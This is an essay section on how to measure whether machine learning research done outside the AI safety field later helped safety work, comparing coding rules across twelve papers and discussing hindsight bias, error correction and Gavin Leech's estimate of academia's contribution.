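
### Types of serendipity

Even a perfect record of motive would not show whether a benefit was a surprise. Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy, separates several kinds of surprise in *Serendipity* (2018), a paper that draws on the archives of the sociologist Robert Merton. Yaqub asks whether the researchers were looking for something in particular and what their discovery turned out to solve. This gives four types, each with the name of a person:

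- **Walpolian:** researchers look for one thing and solve a different problem.
- **Mertonian:** researchers solve the problem they were working on, but by a route they had not expected.
- **Bushian:** researchers with no particular target solve a problem that already exists.
- **Stephanian:** researchers with no particular target find something that solves a problem which arises only later.

People who oppose impact stories often have the Bushian and Stephanian types in mind, because researchers without a target have little to put in an application. In the Walpolian and Mertonian cases, the researchers had a goal they could have explained to a reviewer.

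Machine unlearning is closest to the Walpolian type, since Cao and Yang were trying to remove people's data, not knowledge useful for weapons. It also resembles the Stephanian type, because chatbots that could advise on weapons did not exist in 2015. None of the four types quite describes this combination of a definite original target and a new problem that arose later.

It is harder to measure how often such surprises happen than to give examples of them. Over a 27-year period, about 10% of grants from the US National Institutes of Health led directly to a patent, but 30% led to articles that patents later cited. The chance that a patent would cite a grant's results did not differ systematically between basic and applied research. These figures show that much of the benefit is indirect and would be missed by counting only the researchers' own patents. But we can't infer that the benefit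 was unexpected, because a company may have used a result as the researcher had hoped.

To measure surprise, someone would have to compare what researchers promised in their grant applications with what other people later did with the results.

### What carries over to machine learning

The most important lesson for machine learning is that studies that begin with successes can show what share of useful research had no practical aim, but not how likely research without a practical aim was to become useful. Isenson acknowledged that Hindsight had studied only successes and had no comparison group, partly because failure is hard to define. For example, the Navaho missile never entered service, yet Isenson called it a "most prolific" source of technology for other weapons. TRACES and Comroe and Dripps also began with successes.

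This matters even more in machine learning, because safety papers are a small minority. The 2026 conference dataset contains 2,328 safety papers and 53,466 others. If 5% of the safety papers and 0.5% of the others eventually helped safety researchers, that would be about 116 safety papers and 267 others. Roughly 70% of the useful papers would then come from people who were not working on safety. A funder choosing a safety paper at random would still be ten times as likely to pick a useful one as a funder choosing at random from the rest.

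Comroe and Dripps's rule would also be less reliable in machine learning. Medical researchers have good reason to mention patients, because a link to disease helps them get funded and published. If a medical paper doesn't mention patients, that is fairly good evidence that helping them wasn't the motive. The absence of TAI from a machine learning paper is much weaker evidence about motive, since researchers who worried about TAI often had reasons to leave it out.

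The choice of period may matter less. Safety researchers proposed a use for adversarial training within about 18 months of the 2014 paper that developed it, so a 20-year limit would exclude little of the work on modern neural networks. The period would matter more for the underlying mathematics. Every paper on the subject relies on calculus and statistics, and a historian who traced methods back that far would give almost all the credit to people who worked before computers existed.

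A historian of AI safety also has no agreed set of successes to trace back. The Hindsight teams could take a weapon apart and ask where each component came from, and Comroe and Dripps could ask specialists which treatments had helped patients most. No one has yet made TAI safe, and researchers still disagree about whether methods such as unlearning help at all. The historian has to choose which methods count as successes before tracing their origins, and people who disagree about what will make AI safe will choose different ones.

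## How the coding rule changes the record of unforeseen payoffs

Even if historians of AI safety agreed on which machine learning methods had made AI safer, their records of unforeseen payoffs would still differ, because one might count a paper as a lucky find and another might count it as planned safety research. Twelve papers are enough to show how large the difference can be.

These twelve papers were hand-picked from interpretability, adversarial robustness, fairness and privacy, where coding is hard, and none of them is openly about TAI. The percentages below show how much a coding rule can change a result, but they are not estimates of how often safety benefits from other people's research. The exercise also assumes that every paper later proved useful to safety researchers, although people still argue about some of the methods, especially unlearning.

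### Twelve papers under four rules

Each rule asks a different question:

- Stated motive: do the authors give reducing harm from AI systems as a reason for the work? Discrimination and leaks of personal data count as harm.
- Counterfactual test: would the authors probably not have written the paper if nobody had worried about TAI?
- Subject matter: does the topic fall under ETO's broad definition, which covers robustness, explainability and bias but leaves out most work on privacy?
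- Affiliation or funding: did an author belong to a safety organisation, or did a safety funder support the work?

A "yes" makes the paper safety research under that rule. A "no" puts it in the record as an unforeseen payoff.

| Paper | Stated motive | Counterfactual test | Subject matter | Affiliation or funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues (2013) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Biggio and colleagues (2013) | No | No | Yes | No |
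| Cao and Yang (2015) | Yes | No | Ambiguous | No |
| Abadi and colleagues (2016) | Yes | No | No | Ambiguous |
| Alain and Bengio (2016) | No | No | Yes | Ambiguous |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Koh and Liang (2017) | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Yes | Yes |
| *Feature Visualization* (2017) | No | No | Yes | Ambiguous |
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Yes | Yes |
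| Wong and Kolter (2018) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) | Yes | No | Yes | Ambiguous |
| Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper, which tests classifiers on blurred and noisy images, was missing from Riedel and Deibel's database. It gets a "yes" for stated motive because Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to show which classifiers suit safety-critical uses.

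The stated motives of the two verification papers don't match what their funding would suggest. Wong and Kolter, who had US military funding, give a reason related to harm, arguing that many machine learning systems are high-stakes and that being fooled even once could have very serious consequences. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, whose line of work had support from two safety funders, write about a "serious vulnerability" and ending the arms race between attackers and defenders, but they do not say who might get hurt, so their stated motive is ambiguous. Koh and Liang's is also ambiguous, because a coder could see tracing a hospital model's mistakes as preventing harm or as ordinary debugging.

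Under the counterfactual test, the case for coding Raghunathan and colleagues' paper "no" is that Wong and Kolter independently wrote a similar one at about the same time. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, on a standard set of handwritten digits, no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push their network's error above 35%. Wong and Kolter proved a limit of 5.8% for a larger network. The case for "yes" is that people worried about TAI may have funded this particular paper, and they may have funded Koh and Liang's too.

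Coding by affiliation gives the most ambiguous results. Olah, first author of *Feature Visualization*, worked at Google but also advised Open Philanthropy. Alain and Bengio were at Mila, a Montreal institute that the compilers of the 2026 conference dataset count as a safety organisation, though it had no such reputation in 2016. Abadi's co-author Ian Goodfellow did his work on the privacy paper at Google but had moved to OpenAI by the time it came out. Hendrycks was a PhD student who later founded the Center for AI Safety.

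A code can be clear and still misrepresent why researchers did the work. The regional government of Sardinia funded part of Biggio and colleagues' work, including through a project on sharing multimedia over social networks. A coder who assumed that the authors shared the funder's purpose would miss their interest in malware.

The non-safety share is the percentage of the twelve papers that do not count as safety research under a given coding rule. It is lowest if every ambiguous paper turns out to be safety research and highest if none does.

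| Rule | Yes | Ambiguous | No | Lowest share | Leaving out ambiguous papers | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated motive | 6 | 2 | 4 | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| Counterfactual test | 0 | 2 | 10 | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Subject matter | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| Affiliation or funding | 2 | 4 | 6 | 50% | 75% | 83% |

The share ranges from 8% to 100% across the four rules. Someone who wants the record to look strong can use the counterfactual test, a sceptic can use subject matter, and both can defend their rule as reasonable.

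A coder who could pick a different rule for each paper would have even more freedom, and could report any share from 0% to 100%. Ten of the twelve papers get a clear "yes" under one rule and a clear "no" under another. The other two, by Koh and Liang and by Raghunathan and colleagues, get at least one "ambiguous". A historian who argues each case on its merits, citing the grant for one paper and the introduction for another, may be switching rules without noticing.

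The definition of harm affects the share more than the ambiguous papers do. Coding the two ambiguous stated motives one way or the other can change the share by 17 percentage points. If only harm from TAI counted, all twelve papers would get a "no" for stated motive and the share would be 100%, at least 50 points higher than when any harm counts.

The results also depend on which papers are sampled and on counting every paper equally. If four papers openly about TAI replaced four that fail the counterfactual test, the range under that test would fall from 83–100% to 50–67%. If Szegedy and colleagues' paper counted as ten papers, the lowest share by stated motive would rise from 33% to 62%.

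### Why a few papers matter

A bigger sample would not remove the problem, because the result depends on only a small part of the literature. Of the 55,794 papers in the 2026 conference dataset, 53,466 fell outside the safety class. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 of these later helped safety researchers, and a second coder then reclassifies eight of them as safety research.

The number of useful papers from outside safety falls from 20 to 12, a drop of 40%. The total number of outside papers falls by only about 0.015%, from 53,466 to 53,458, so the success rate of outside work also drops by 40%, from 0.037% to 0.022%.

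A comparison with safety papers changes even more, because the eight papers are also added to the safety group. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 20 of the 2,328 safety papers also proved useful. Before the change, a safety paper was 23 times as likely to be useful as any other paper. Afterwards, with 28 useful papers out of 2,336, it is 53 times as likely. A funder could reach quite different conclusions from those two figures, although only the coding of eight papers changed.

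A coder could easily make eight mistakes, since misjudging one paper in a thousand would misplace about 53 of the 53,466. Most of these would be papers that nobody in safety ever used, so those errors would hardly affect the record. But useful papers are more likely than others to be hard to classify, because safety researchers tend to borrow from work close to their own. Papers far from safety, such as one on a new method for compressing video, are easy to classify and unlikely to be in the record.

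People also check the motives behind useful papers more carefully. A historian who finds that an outside paper helped safety may look up its grants, read interviews with its authors and learn that they were worried about AI. Nobody does that for the other 53,446 papers. If some of those had equally worried authors, they stay in the outside group while similar papers that succeeded move to the safety group. The success rate will then look too low for outside work and too high for safety work.

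### Hindsight in the coding

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable, or more clearly intended, once we know it happened. A coder who knows that safety researchers later used a paper can easily find in it signs of concern about safety.

Some wording in the adversarial-example papers can be misread as concern about AI risk. Szegedy and colleagues were describing a puzzle about image classifiers when they wrote that neural networks have "intrinsic blind spots", but someone who has read a decade of later work on AI risk may take the phrase as a warning. They also suggested that training on their altered images might make networks more accurate. In an early test on handwritten digits, it cut the error rate to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with an ordinary method. Raghunathan and colleagues wrote that classifiers "fail catastrophically",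 meaning that accuracy drops almost to zero under attack, but a coder with existential risk in mind could take "catastrophically" as evidence of a safety motive.

Later careers have a similar effect. Ilya Sutskever, one of Szegedy's co-authors, worked at Google in 2013 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence more than ten years later. That is hard for a coder to ignore, even though it is almost no evidence of why seven people wrote a paper on image classifiers.

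In these examples, hindsight makes the record look weaker than it is because it leads coders to classify outside papers as safety papers. Hindsight can also make the record look stronger than it is. A coder who expects a story about a lucky discovery may remember that a paper was about spam or image search and overlook a sentence about accidents. The size and direction of the bias probably depend on what the coder has heard about the paper.

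Hindsight affects claim (b), that nobody foresaw the benefit, even more than claims about motive. Coders can find evidence of a motive in texts and grants, but to judge whether anyone could have foreseen a use, they have to imagine not knowing about it.

### Correcting for coding errors

If a historian knows how often coders make mistakes, a formula can correct the share they report:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

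The observed share is the fraction of useful papers that the coders marked as not motivated by safety, and the true share is the fraction that really were not. Sensitivity is the fraction of papers not motivated by safety that the coders marked correctly, and specificity is the same fraction for safety-motivated papers.

Suppose sensitivity is 0.7 and specificity is 0.9. Hindsight could produce this pattern, since the coders read a safety motive into 30% of the papers that had none and missed only 10% of the real ones. If they report a share of 40%, the true share is

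(0.4 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

If 50 of 100 papers were truly not safety-motivated, the coders would correctly mark 35 of them as outside work. They would also wrongly mark 5 of the 50 safety-motivated papers as outside work, for a total of 40, which matches the 40% they reported.

The correction depends heavily on which kind of mistake is more common. If the two rates are swapped, so that sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7, an observed 40% implies a true share of 17% instead of 50%. A historian who knew only that the coders were right about 80% of the time could not choose between these figures.

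The formula is almost useless when coders are inaccurate. In the *RAFT* test, crowdworkers using Riedel and Deibel's rule sorted about 61% of papers correctly. If both rates were 0.61, an observed share of 40% would imply a true share of about 5%, and an observed 60% would imply about 95%. If the two rates add up to 1, the coders do no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

Correcting for coding errors can also give impossible answers. With sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.9, an observed share of 8% becomes a corrected share of about −3%, which means that the error rates are wrong for these papers or the sample is too small. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 randomly chosen papers, an observed share of 40% has a margin of about 10 points either way before the correction and about 16 after it.

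To measure the two error rates, a historian needs papers that turned out to be useful and whose real motive is known from better evidence, such as letters from the time. Coders may judge obscure papers accurately but famous ones badly, so error rates from obscure papers would not correct for hindsight.

None of this helps with a disagreement over definitions, because the formula only works if there is a true answer that the coders sometimes miss. If two historians disagree about whether discrimination is a safety problem, neither is making an error that the formula could correct.

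### Private motives and the three claims

Even a perfectly corrected share would mainly support claim (a), that safety was not among the authors' motives. But the argument against requiring impact stories depends on claim (c), that the work would not have met that requirement.

A private safety motive weakens claim (a) but doesn't always weaken claim (c). In the second version of Dana's story, for example, Dana worried about AI but had no convincing impact story. A coder who learns of such a motive has to move the paper to the safety column, which lowers the non-safety share. Yet the paper is still a good example of research that a demand for impact stories could prevent.

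*Feature Visualization* is a weak example of an unforeseen payoff. Olah probably had safety in mind in 2017, and by the following year he and his co-authors had published an explanation of how interpretability could help with safety. If asked, he might well have been able to write an impact story for the earlier paper.

The twelve papers also show how much claims (a) and (c) can differ. If claim (a) is only about TAI, all twelve appear to support it, judging by what their authors wrote. For claim (c), the result depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who accepts any credible reduction in harm would probably have approved the six papers with a clear "yes" for stated motive, because their authors had already published that reason. The two with safety grants would probably pass as well, since a funder has usually accepted some account of how the work could help. Of the remaining four, Biggio and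 colleagues could have cited better protection against malware as a reduction in harm.

A reviewer who wanted a story about TAI would probably have rejected far more of them, perhaps all but the two with safety grants. The share of this sample that supports claim (c) could therefore range from about 25% to 83%, depending on how strict the imagined reviewer is. That strictness affects the share as much as the coding rule affects the results for motive, but people who cite past payoffs rarely specify how strict a reviewer they have in mind.

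### Leech's estimate of academia's contribution

The same difficulty affects attempts to add up what outsiders have contributed. The best-known attempt is *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, which won fourth place in an essay prize from the Centre for Effective Altruism for July 2020. Its author, Gavin Leech, was then a PhD student and declared this as a conflict of interest.

Leech separates the dedicated safety community from the rest of academia mostly by affiliation. Independent researchers, researchers at organisations such as MIRI, and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI count as dedicated, as does the part of the community that works at universities, which Leech puts at perhaps a third. Leech counts everyone else in academic AI only to the extent that their work overlaps with safety, and discounts that work by 80%.

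The overlap formula multiplies several guesses, so it helps to put numbers in. Suppose 60% of AI work is on capabilities and 5% on short-term safety, 10% of the capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety, and 20% of short-term safety work overlaps with long-term safety. These four percentages are invented and are not Leech's. The relevant share is then

(0.60 × 0.10 × 0.20) + (0.05 × 0.20) = 0.012 + 0.010 = 2.2%

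Applying this to Leech's lower figure of 84,000 academics gives about 1,850 people doing relevant work. For comparison, a review of safety research from 2019 that Leech cites covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the dedicated community.

| Discount on academic work | Equivalent number of dedicated researchers | Compared with the 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,660 | 15 times as many |
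| 80% | about 370 | 3.4 times as many |
| 98% | about 37 | one-third as many |

Vojta Kovařík would not have been surprised by a discount of either 10% or 98% to account for researchers not trying to solve the problem. Academia contributes far more than the dedicated community under one of these discounts and far less under the other.

Moving people between the two groups also has a large effect, even though their research stays the same. If the third of the dedicated community who work at universities were counted as academics, the academic total at a 98% discount would rise from one-third of the dedicated community's to about equal to it.

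Leech considered 80% a heavy discount and set it high so that the estimate would be a lower bound. The discount reflects familiar complaints about academia, such as the pressure to publish quickly and to conform. Leech deliberately left out advantages that could offset them, including experienced supervisors, influence on policy and access to government funding.

Buck Shlegeris thought the discount should be larger because alignment probably needs focused attention, but he still gave about 30% weight to Leech being roughly right about the relative contributions. He estimated that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With the invented inputs above, attributing 70% to 110 people would mean discounting academic work by about 97%. Shlegeris added that many people who do safety research at universities have supervisors without much insight into long-term alignment.

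Leech accepted that weighting by value would be better than a headcount, and said that the academic achievements listed in the essay were only those that came to mind. Leech also saw a deeper disagreement about how far general skill in AI research carries over to alignment. The essay concedes that a single discount would be a mistake if short-term and long-term problems are two separate classes and work on one does almost nothing for the other. In that case, academic work might have helped a great deal with robustness but hardly at all with, say, AI systems that deceive their overseers, and a single average would not accurately describe its contribution to either.

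Rohin Shah largely agreed with Shlegeris, and would much rather have had the dedicated community's contributions over the previous decade than everyone else's. Shah also doubted that many of the academic fields Leech listed would matter much for aligning highly capable AI. But Shah objected mainly to the conclusion, because almost any cause has a large related academic field. It would be strange, for example, to say that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many biologists study animals. Shah did expect people outside the community, especially in industry, to do much more safety work in future.

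Shah's objection is a good reason not to use the estimate to decide how neglected safety is. It does not count against the record of unforeseen payoffs, since biologists may well have made discoveries that help animals without meaning to. Shlegeris's objection does apply to the record, because a long list of outside papers could still have contributed little if the most important papers came from people trying to make AI safe.

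In a later comment, Leech wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and asked for any measure of productivity that could replace the headcount. A record of past payoffs could provide one by comparing how often outside papers and safety papers helped. But reclassifying eight invented papers changed the ratio between those rates from 23 to 53, so the record would need much more careful coding before anyone could use it to set a discount.

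### A protocol for coding motive

A historian could avoid most of these problems, or at least make them visible, with the following steps:

1. Fix the rules and the sample before anyone starts coding. Each rule should specify which harms count, whether one author's motive is enough, and whether evidence from after publication is allowed. The sample should include randomly chosen papers that nobody in safety ever used.
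2. Give the papers to at least two coders who do not know how people later used them. Remove authors' names, citation counts and prizes, and ask the coders which papers they recognised anyway, so that the historian can report those separately.
3. Have different people judge whether each paper proved useful, without seeing the codes for motive.
4. Score each motive on its own scale, as Stokes did with understanding and use. Curiosity, harm to people now, crime and TAI each need one. Whether the authors could have supplied an impact story belongs in another column.
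5. Use "ambiguous" when the evidence conflicts and "unknown" when there is none. Coders should not have to guess.
6. Publish the results under every rule, with the lowest and highest shares, the coders' rate of agreement and the code for each paper.

Hiding later uses from the coders will be the hardest step. Most machine learning researchers would recognise the ostriches in Szegedy and colleagues' paper, so coders from a neighbouring field such as statistics might do better. Language models could code thousands of papers cheaply, but current models have also been trained on the later literature, and telling them to ignore it does not hide it from them. A historian can estimate how much hindsight changes the coding by telling half of the coders about the later uses and comparing their answers with the other half's.

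An entry for Wong and Kolter's paper might look like this:

| Question | Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authors want to understand networks for its own sake? | Low | They present the work as a way to protect classifiers |
| Did they want to reduce harm from present systems? | Yes | They point to high-stakes uses and the cost of being fooled once |
| Did they want to stop crime? | Ambiguous | They write about attackers but describe no particular crime |
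| Did they want to reduce harm from TAI? | Unknown | They do not mention it, and no private evidence is on record |
| Did a safety funder support the work? | No | They had an award from DARPA |
| Could they have supplied an impact story? | Yes for present systems, arguable for TAI | Steinhardt saw its promise for TAI, but Riedel thought its motivation too near-term |

A paper coded "unknown" could be recoded if someone asked its authors why they did the work. Contacting authors is laborious, so a historian might write only to those whose papers proved useful. That would bring back the uneven checking that distorts success rates, unless the historian also asked about a similar number of papers that safety researchers never used.
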